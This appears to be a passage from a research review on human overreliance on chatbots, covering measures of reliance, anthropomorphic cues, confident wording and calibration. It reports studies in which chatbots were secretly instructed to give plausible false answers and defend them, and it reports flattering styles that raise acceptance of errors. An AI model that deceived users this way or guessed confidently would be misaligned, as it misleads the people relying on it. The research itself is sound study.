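Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 56 questions on which the person and the system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on themselves. Many studies include such questions. If we count every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, Ana overrelied on nine of the chatbot's 20 wrong answers, or 45%. But she had made eight of those mistakes before she saw the advice, and leaving them out gives one case of overreliance out of 12, or 8%. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies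 that used the broader count, ten that followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two that used a third scheme, so two published rates of overreliance may not be comparable.

The stricter count misses some harm, though. A chatbot that agrees with a mistake can harm the person by making them surer of it. If Ana had been about to look up one of those eight answers and stopped because the chatbot agreed with her, the two-part measure would miss it.

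### Reading the two-part measure

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants received advice from a support vector machine, a much simpler kind of program than a language model. It classified 86% of reviews correctly, but the researchers chose each participant's 16 reviews so that exactly half of the advice was correct. Participants switched from a wrong first answer after correct advice 30% of the time, and kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice 72% of the time.

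Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. That seems too generous. If people switched to right advice 30% of the time, they kept their own answer the other 70%, about as often as they did when the advice was wrong. Relative self-reliance therefore means little unless it is reported with relative AI reliance.

When the program also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a change of borderline statistical significance, and relative self-reliance hardly changed. Average trust in the program was nearly the same with the highlighting (4.40 on a seven-point scale) as without it (4.45), so a study that measured only trust would have missed the rise in AI reliance.

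A single overall score has a different problem, which is that it can rise without people getting any better at spotting the system's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If a system is usually right, people can raise their score just by accepting more of its advice. Ana, for example, could go from 60 right answers to 80 by accepting everything.

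Accepting everything is sometimes a sensible policy. Schemmer and colleagues note that if a system's errors have no pattern a person could detect, the person does best by always following either the system or their own judgment, whichever is right more often. Someone who always followed Ana's chatbot would have a relative self-reliance of zero and still do far better than Ben. Schemmer and colleagues therefore treat a perfect score on both parts as a theoretical goal, and say that people rely appropriately when person and system together do better than either alone. Ana meets this standard, because her 82 is higher than both her own 60 and the chatbot's 80, but the people judging hotel reviews did not.

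### Long conversations and open questions

All these calculations require the user's answers before and after the advice, and an answer key to grade both. Ordinary chatbot use often provides none of these. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the older measures fail for language models because people use the models interactively and for nearly everything, and because the output is long and complex.

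A woman might plan a week of hiking with a chatbot over thirty messages. She has no plan at the start, and the chatbot's third reply shapes what she asks in her tenth message. She rejects the route it suggests but keeps its advice to start before dawn. Its directions to the trailhead are right, but its water estimate is wrong. Her reliance can't sensibly be recorded as a single decision to switch to the chatbot's answer or refuse it. If she also asks whether to invite her estranged brother, researchers have no answer key for scoring the advice.

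Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements, including measuring how much of the model's text ends up in the user's work. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, while similarity scores compare the meaning of sentences or paragraphs. In a long conversation, researchers could track these scores from turn to turn to see whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. The measures show how much a user adopted, but not whether adopting it was wise. The only important edit might be a one-character change, such as "2 litres" to "6 litres".

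Another proposal is to record whether users check the output, for example by logging when they click on sources or ask follow-up questions. Heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the standard measures show no problem, as when a user accepts a hundred answers without reading them and all happen to be correct. In controlled studies, researchers can also plant errors and compare how often people rely on the output with how often it is correct.

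For questions without a right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by its results. Reliance would be appropriate if the user got the desired outcome, and overreliance if they did not. Underreliance would mean not relying on the model and missing an outcome it would have provided. For advice and planning, researchers might have to wait days or weeks to learn the outcome.

This definition seems to be the weakest of the proposals, because outcomes depend on luck. By this definition, a hiker who packs too little water on a chatbot's advice has relied appropriately if the day turns out cool and cloudy, and one who follows excellent advice has overrelied if he breaks an ankle. The definition is a poor way to judge any one person's decision, but it may work for comparing two versions of a product, because luck averages out over many users.

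### Planted errors and mouse clicks

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people use a mouse and keyboard. They recruited 77 people from two universities and gave them a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, with secret instructions to supply plausible false information and stand by it if challenged. Participants had 15 minutes for each piece of work:

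- ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without;
- summarising a 700-word science article, about which the chatbot made 11 planted errors;
- planning a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 planted errors such as wrong admission prices.

For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the ranking, it was the difference between the participant's results with and without the chatbot. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers split these records into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to help group similar sequences of actions. Of 154 groups, 54 passed tests of consistency on new data, and 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low overreliance.

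The study found five patterns. While planning the trip, high scorers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited what they pasted. Low scorers did so one to three times and sometimes revised the text. They also often read the task carefully before using the chatbot. In the ranking task, high scorers switched between the task and the chatbot three or four times in ten seconds, apparently looking up one item at a time, while low scorers read the chatbot's answer and then ranked the items themselves. High scorers moved around the article page in large jumps, while low scorers corrected particular words.

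The fifth pattern is more surprising. Some high scorers paused for a long time and then questioned the chatbot about its ranking, so they had noticed that something might be wrong. One reported telling it why they disagreed, "and it convinced me". Asking follow-up questions is one of the checking behaviours that Ibrahim and colleagues would record, but it doesn't protect users if the chatbot is their only source.

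Building an overreliance alarm on these patterns would be premature, and Liu and colleagues write that they have too little data for a predictive model. The link between copying and overreliance also comes partly from the experiment's design. The chatbot's travel advice was full of planted errors, so anyone who copied more of it was likely to keep more of them. The same person pasting just as quickly from an accurate chatbot would have an overreliance score near zero. Copying without editing may therefore be better evidence that someone isn't checking than that they are accepting mistakes. The time limit probably encouraged copying without editing too. Each short window was also given the score for the whole task, so a minute of careful reading counted as high overreliance if the person later accepted every error.

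### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond to deliberately wrong answers from an AI, in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. They use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and deliberation. Participants solved seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

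In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8%.

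That last figure is the source of the claim in The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time. It comes from the first experiment alone and excludes everyone who did not open the chat. Across all the puzzles for which the chat was set to give a wrong answer, participants looked at that answer and followed it about 42% of the time. In the three experiments together, those who opened the chat followed wrong answers 73.2% of the time.

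Even the lower figure probably overstates how often the assistant misled people. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, so they cannot separate people who changed their minds from people who would have written "ten cents" anyway. Participants working alone were wrong on 54% of the puzzles, and the assistant's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the assistant's effect, because the study assigned the assistant at random. If the assistant affected only those who opened the chat, their accuracy on these puzzles fell by about 27 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

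The term "surrender" is also stronger than the data can support. Shaw and Nave counted participants as surrendering whenever they followed a wrong answer, even if they had worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake, and then saw the assistant give the same answer.

The rate also depends on what is at stake. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they looked up, compared with 20.0% among people without the payment and feedback. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit barely changed how often people followed wrong answers (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without), though it lowered overall accuracy.

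In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the assistant were more confident in their own answers than people without it (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who reported more trust in AI were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. Neither result shows how accurate participants thought the assistant was, because the study measured trust on a short scale and did not ask them to estimate how many of its answers were right. Some participants may have copied answers they doubted to finish sooner.

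## Human-like conversation and assumed competence

Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that his landlord is keeping his deposit. The chatbot says it is sorry to hear this, adds "I'd start with your lease", and asks how long he lived there. He answers politely, as he would a person. After a few more messages, he assumes the chatbot has reasoned through the lease and will remember his case tomorrow. He therefore expects it to know tenancy law and writes to his landlord on its advice.

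The DeepMind taxonomy explains overestimation roughly as a sequence in which conversational cues prompt a social response, the user infers other human traits, and the user's estimate of the system's competence rises with them. The sequence can stop at any point. The tenant might be polite to the chatbot without attributing human traits to it, or find it kind but still doubt that it knows any law. Experiments support the first two steps fairly well, but the evidence is much weaker for the step to competence, which matters most for overestimation.

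### Social responses without belief

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues showed that people treat computers in some of the ways they treat each other, such as by being polite to them. Lombard and Xu discuss this finding under its usual name, "computers are social actors". Researchers tended to reject anthropomorphism as the explanation because they took the word to mean "a sincere, conscious belief" that computers are human or deserve to be treated as human.

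Kim and Sundar (2012), in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, asked whether people anthropomorphise computers mindfully or mindlessly. People who do it mindfully decide that the machine has human qualities, while people who do it mindlessly judge it in human terms, perhaps as friendly or rude, without thinking it is more than a machine. Kim and Sundar varied whether a health website had a human-like agent and how interactive the site was. They found evidence of mindless anthropomorphism, with implications for how credible users found the site's information.

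A 2012 health website differs greatly from a modern chatbot, and psychologists still disagree about why people respond socially to technology. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) describe mixed findings on whether mindlessness or anthropomorphism drives these responses, while Lombard and Xu treat mindless and mindful anthropomorphism as complementary.

A mindless response is poor evidence of overestimation. Thanking a chatbot, for example, involves no mistake about what it can do. The tenant overestimates the chatbot only if its manner changes how often he expects it to be right.

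### What makes a chatbot seem human

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers then asked them what had made it seem human or not. About 32% of participants mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it responded. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

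When the same participants filled in rating scales, however, 75% placed the chatbot towards the "conscious" end. Asking about consciousness seems to produce an opinion that many people would not otherwise have volunteered. Surveys of how many users believe chatbots are conscious may therefore reveal little about what users are thinking about while chatting.

Human-like cues also build up over a conversation. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tracked 14 human-like behaviours in simulated five-turn conversations with four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. In all four, more than half of the messages used first-person pronouns, and more than half validated the user's feelings or views. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after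 the opening reply, so a test of only one reply would miss many of them.

To test whether these behaviours affect real people, they asked 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first instructed to show many of the behaviours and the second to show few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first version scored 4 on average and the second 3.25. This is good evidence for the first step of the mechanism, but it cannot show which behaviours mattered, because the instructions changed many at once. The study also did not measure whether people thought the more human-like version was more competent.

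*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) varied two human-like cues separately. Its participants, 2,165 American adults, saw prewritten answers to 20 questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Half of them also heard a computer-generated voice read the answers aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The voice raised ratings of human-likeness by less than one point out of 25, and the choice between "I" and "the system" had no measurable effect on those ratings.

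Warmth appears to affect how human-like a model seems more than competence does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, independently, the same three levels of competence. Each of the 58 participants, mostly students, tried all nine combinations. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, with most of the rise between minimal and medium. Competence had no measurable effect on perceived human-likeness.

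### From human-likeness to competence

In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested the later steps on 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries. The researchers told participants they were talking to a language model, which was again GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a human name and picture, wrote informally, varied its response time, and showed warmth and empathy. The least human-like version had a robot icon and kept to a neutral, factual style.

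Participants rated the first version about 0.4 points more human-like on a five-point scale. They also rated it higher on qualities such as personality and empathy, as the second step of the mechanism predicts. Their ratings of its competence and intelligence did not measurably change, so people apparently inferred some human traits from others, but not the ability to get things right.

The conversations were a weak test of competence, though. Someone who has spent four minutes discussing favourite dishes with a chatbot has had little reason to question its competence, and might judge it differently after asking about a lease.

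Cohn and colleagues did ask about factual answers and found some support for the claim, since people who heard the voice rated the same answers as more accurate. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses data from 1,485 of the original participants and reports that the voice had an odds ratio of 1.12 for accuracy ratings and 1.14 for competence ratings, where 1 would mean no effect. Both effects are small, and the effect on competence was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included education, race and gender. The effects may not have come from the voice sounding human, because people who heard each answer also read it, and the experiment had no obviously robotic voice for comparison.

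Participants in the 2024 experiment who found the system more human-like also rated it as much more trustworthy. This correlation is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it appears, because one of the five items on the human-likeness scale asked how competent the system was. People who thought highly of its answers would tend to rate it higher on both measures, even if its manner had no effect on them. Neither the voice nor the word "I" changed ratings of overall trustworthiness, and neither had a general effect on whether people said they would check the answers elsewhere.

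The results from Kadambi and colleagues are harder to fit to a simple account in which people trust a chatbot more because it seems more human. Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points out of seven but did not make the chatbot seem more human. In a parallel experiment with 57 other people, a chatbot that appeared to share the user's feelings seemed about half a point more human but was no more trusted. A chatbot that showed an understanding of those feelings was trusted about half a point more and seemed about 0.4 points more human.

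Most of the trust in this study was therefore a sensible reaction to better answers. Warmth added 0.6 points, about a quarter as much as competence, and did so at every level of competence. The effect of warmth is a concern because a friendly tone is no reason to expect a correct answer about the deposit.

### Trust and taking advice

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested whether people act on advice labelled as ChatGPT's, which ratings of trust do not show. In the study, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw the advice and could change their minds. The advice actually came from earlier human participants and was right about 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own answers. When the advice disagreed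 with them, participants switched to it 58% of the time.

They also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other mental capacities. The capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers called intelligence (such as reasoning and memory) and experience (such as happiness and fear). Ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Among people who rated ChatGPT low on experience, every ten extra points for intelligence were associated with about three percentage points more switching. People who rated it higher on experience tended to switch slightly less. Consciousness had a very weak negative correlation with switching (−0.10), and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one.

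On this evidence, users who think ChatGPT has feelings are not more likely to accept its answers about populations. However, people who thought it more conscious did report trusting it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. With only a questionnaire, it would have seemed that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people rely on it.

These are correlations, and the experimenters did not try to change anyone's view of ChatGPT's mind. The link with intelligence is not very surprising, because someone who rates a system highly on knowing and reasoning already thinks it is competent. Still, the link suggests that warnings about overreliance should focus on what a chatbot knows rather than on whether it has feelings.

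Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured behaviour with a trust game, in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, with real rewards at stake. The most and least human-like versions received almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out a difference as large as 0.2. People engaged more with the human-like version, by 0.25 standard deviations. But a trust game mainly measures whether people expect a partner to treat them fairly, and the tenant could be sure that a chatbot wouldn't cheat him while still wondering whether it had the law right.

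*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested overreliance more directly. In the study, 199 people received six difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis, emotional words, and "Amazing question!" at the start. Everyone could search the web. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one.

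Because the two versions contained the same facts and people were randomly assigned to them, the difference can be attributed to style. This is the best evidence among these studies that a human-like manner leads people to accept mistakes. Yazan and colleagues call the influence subconscious, but a count of matching answers cannot establish that by itself. They also suggest that the warm version may have made people less certain. If so, warmth could increase overreliance without making anyone think more highly of the chatbot. They cite Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), who found that people put more trust in an extroverted financial adviser built on a language model, although its guidance was objectively worse.

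Reviews that pool older and newer experiments find that human-like features have modest or inconsistent effects. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Klein, who found that human-like cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on users' social responses. These responses include rapport and attitudes as well as trust, so a chatbot that people liked more but didn't trust more would still increase the measured effect. Several of the experiments on human-like features covered in the systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions.

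### Differences between countries and tasks

In the first experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave a chatbot an average of 3.98 out of five for human-likeness, while people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave the same chatbot 3.29. The taxonomies, however, describe the mechanism as if it worked the same way for everyone.

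In the second experiment, human-like design made Brazilians more inclined to use AI again and to say they trusted it. Japanese participants who saw the human name, picture and informal style without the added warmth reported less trust and less interest in using AI again. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on culture and that rules should reflect this.

That conclusion goes further than the country results allow. Each version of the chatbot had only about 100 users per country. Comparing three human-like versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries took 108 comparisons, and about five would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. The researchers call these results exploratory. They are a good reason not to assume that findings from Americans apply in Japan, but they are too weak to justify separate rules for each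 country.

The task may also matter. In the 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, the word "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. They suggest that "I" may sound like an expert's voice in the medication answers and like mere opinion in the career answers. This explanation is plausible but untested. Kadambi and colleagues report that a chatbot's manner had stronger effects when the subject was personal, such as relationship advice, although the subject explained little of the variation in their main results.

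The youngest adults in the 2026 re-analysis, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like, trustworthy and accurate than older participants did. But the voice raised accuracy ratings by a similar amount in every generation, so there is no sign that growing up with such technology makes people less susceptible to the voice's effect.

### Keeping or removing the cues

Some human-like cues help people. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which face-like features improved learning. In experiments by Kadambi and colleagues, people found a chatbot more useful when it was warm (by about half a point out of seven) and when it showed that it understood how they felt (by nearly a point). A voice also lets people who cannot read a screen use a chatbot. Cohn and colleagues suggest that a voice could help patients keep to a treatment plan, but it may persuade them to follow a bad plan just as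 readily. Cohn and colleagues recommend limiting voices to cases where the model's confidence in its information is high.

Developers seem to have removed some cues already. Ibrahim and colleagues think the four chatbots behaved so similarly because developers train them to be friendly but to avoid claiming a family or childhood. Removing more cues appears technically feasible. *HumT DumT* (2025) presents a method of training a model to sound less human and reports that it did not make the model perform worse.

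It is less clear whether users would welcome the change. *HumT DumT* found that people tended to prefer less human-like text, based on more than 400,000 examples from records of people's preferences and use. Some users said that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers longer and less informative, and that phrases like "I can imagine that feeling" could be deceptive. But 76% of participants in the ten-country experiment said they would like a *more* human-like chatbot than the one they had just used. Both findings could be right, since people may want a chatbot to be charming when they chat about food but still prefer a brief reply when they need an answer.

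Much less is known about whether removing cues reduces overestimation. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) collects proposed changes, such as dropping first-person pronouns or having the system state who made it and for what purpose. One of these, from Abercrombie and colleagues in 2023, is to replace "I" with "language models", but they did not measure how this affects users. Cohn and colleagues tested a similar change and found that replacing "I" with "the system" had no overall effect on human-likeness, trustworthiness or perceived accuracy. It lowered perceived accuracy for medication answers, which might be useful, but raised it for career answers.

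Removing warmth has better support, because people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues agreed less with wrong answers when the chatbot was neutral. Even the neutral version scored 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, so the study didn't test a cold chatbot, which might also make people agree less with correct answers. For factual questions, developers would still do better to remove praise such as "Amazing question!" before replacing every "I".

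## Confident wording, explanations and polish

A chatbot's answer can sound confident even without praise or emojis. Suppose it answers a question about tenancy law in one dry paragraph, with three reasons and no hedging. Many readers would take both as signs that the answer is right, although a language model can produce three fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

Before printing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every candidate, and for many kinds of question a higher probability means the answer is more likely to be right. Chatbots don't normally display this internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the result with an invented multiple-choice question. The model gives option C a probability of 0.46 and writes an explanation of why C is right.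 Someone who reads only the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95, but the correct answer is A.

### Model confidence and reader confidence

Steyvers and colleagues measured this difference with 301 people in the United States and three models that are now several generations old: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and Google's PaLM 2. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the results in January 2025.

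GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from a widely used test that ranges from high-school to professional level. For each question, the researchers scaled the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D to add up to one, and took the chosen letter's probability as the model's confidence. GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as the model's confidence.

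Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's own estimate. In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had told the models to make more or less certain, and longer or shorter.

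The table gives the results for the default explanations. A lower ECE and a higher AUC are better.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers | Calibration gap | AUC, model | AUC, readers | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.160 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.137 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.024 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.188 |

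Readers could barely tell the three models' right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. The calibration gap is less consistent and almost disappears for GPT-4o-mini, partly because ECE ignores the direction of an error. GPT-4o-mini's internal confidence was mostly too low, while its readers were often too confident. On a version of the measure that counts only overconfidence, the model scored 0.008 and its readers 0.084.

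The choice of questions probably made readers look worse calibrated than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers wanted questions from every level of model confidence, so they included an unusually large share of hard ones. GPT-4o-mini got 85% right in a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who knew its usual accuracy on trivia would have overestimated it by 22 percentage points in the experiment. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which did about equally well on the full test (51%) and the selected questions (50%). The discrimination gap is the stronger finding because the choice of questions affects it less. A reader who expects the wrong average can still have more confidence in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

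The default explanations may also have sounded more confident than an ordinary reply. The researchers told each model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, which encourages the model to defend it.

Most participants had little to go on except the text. On the multiple-choice questions in both experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers on it. The results may not apply to experts, who can check an explanation against what they know. In the second experiment, readers did better on both measures when the wording matched the model's confidence, so they could use signs of doubt when the text included them.

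### Length and explanations

The second experiment also varied length. GPT-4o-mini's long explanations had a median of 95 words and its short ones 24, while the shortest replies, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", gave no reason. Across the three models, readers were least confident in answers with no explanation, more confident with short explanations, and most confident with long ones. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

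It is reasonable to have more confidence in an answer that comes with a good explanation. Here the explanations apparently did not help, at least for readers who knew little about the subject. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue.

In an experiment reported in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged a model's answers most accurately when the answers were of medium length. Depending on length, they accepted 71% to 81% of right answers but rejected only 25% to 54% of wrong ones. Medium length may work best because readers have nothing to check in a very short answer and too much to check in a very long one.

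Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test with a newer model, DeepSeek R1. They did not measure its internal confidence, so they can't show whether the two gaps have changed. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with R1's answers, half of which were wrong, and paid them 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Some participants saw only the answers, some also saw R1's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), and some also saw an explanation that a second model had written afterwards to argue for the answer.

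Participants thought 57% of the answers were right when shown alone, 65% when shown with the reasoning trace, and 66% when shown with the later explanation. The true figure was always 50%, so explanations increased overestimation, as the earlier experiments would suggest.

Palod and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation are "persuasive but not informative", but their results for reasoning traces are more favorable than that. Participants accepted 60% of right answers without a trace and 75% with one, while their acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. On average, people with traces overestimated the model more but were slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers rose to 58% with the later explanations, but with 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, the difference is only about four judgments. The study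 is too small to settle whether explanations do more good or harm.

A clearer pattern appeared when participants rated how helpful each trace was. In this experiment, finding a trace helpful was a poor reason to believe the answer. When participants found the trace helpful, they judged the answer right 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they judged the answer right 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were correct.

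### Certain wording and missing doubt

Readers can take an AI's answer as certain even when it is worded plainly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of an AI's reply, without the answer. Participants chose between relying on the AI and looking the answer up. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the reply opened with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often when it opened with a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they usually chose to look the answer up.

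The people in this experiment had only a phrase to judge by, so it must have mattered more than it would in a full answer. Still, if readers take a plain statement as a confident one, a model that doesn't indicate its confidence will often seem more certain than it should. The nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 rarely expressed certainty or doubt unless instructed to. When instructed, they expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers they marked as certain were wrong.

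Confident wording can also make people less likely to notice a flaw. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one AI-written explanation of whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers planted errors in most of the explanations and varied how confident they sounded, using words such as "might" and "definitely". With neutral wording, 47.0% of participants reported an error, compared with 40.5% with confident wording. Average trust in the system was 2.70 out of seven in both cases.

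These percentages appear to include the explanations without errors, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues report that the drop was largest for omissions, where a step in the reasoning was missing. Participants noticed only 39% of omissions, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. To notice an omission, a reader has to know what should have been there. Omissions were also the most common error in explanations by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

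### Asking the model how sure it is

A careful user might ask the chatbot how confident it is, as a percentage. The model generates that percentage as text, and it may not match the internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time, so a user who believed the stated percentages would overestimate the models' accuracy by nine points on average. The gap was wider on harder questions because stated confidence fell less than accuracy did.

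Models differ widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 of them on 200 questions, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Two did better than a human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated form of random guessing, and newer models were not always better than older ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could infer an author's age, and for five of six frontier models, stated confidence was not a useful sign of correctness. Average confidence differed so reliably between models that it was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. That is a narrow task, and stated confidence may work better on ordinary factual questions.

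A model's confidence can also depend on who gave the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares how confident models are in an answer when the user gives it and when the model gives it. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero if the user had given the answer but as high as 60% if the model had. A chatbot may therefore report higher confidence in an answer it has just given than in the same answer presented as the user's own in a new conversation.

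### Why training favours sure answers

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its probabilities tend to become well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how training penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model's high probabilities were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 shows good calibration on multiple-choice questions after the first stage and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for preferred outputs.

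Even a well-calibrated model makes things up. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to give a date only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, each of which would have looked like a retrieved fact on its own.

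Later training could teach models to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the other 30 right. The model that answers "I don't know" to those 30 scores 70, and the one that guesses scores about 76. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

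A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% likely to be right.

This is a good explanation of why models guess, but a weaker one of why the guesses sound certain. On most of these tests, "probably B" would presumably earn the same point as "definitely B". Kalai and colleagues also did not train a model under different scoring to see whether it behaved differently, relying instead on mathematics and a survey of tests.

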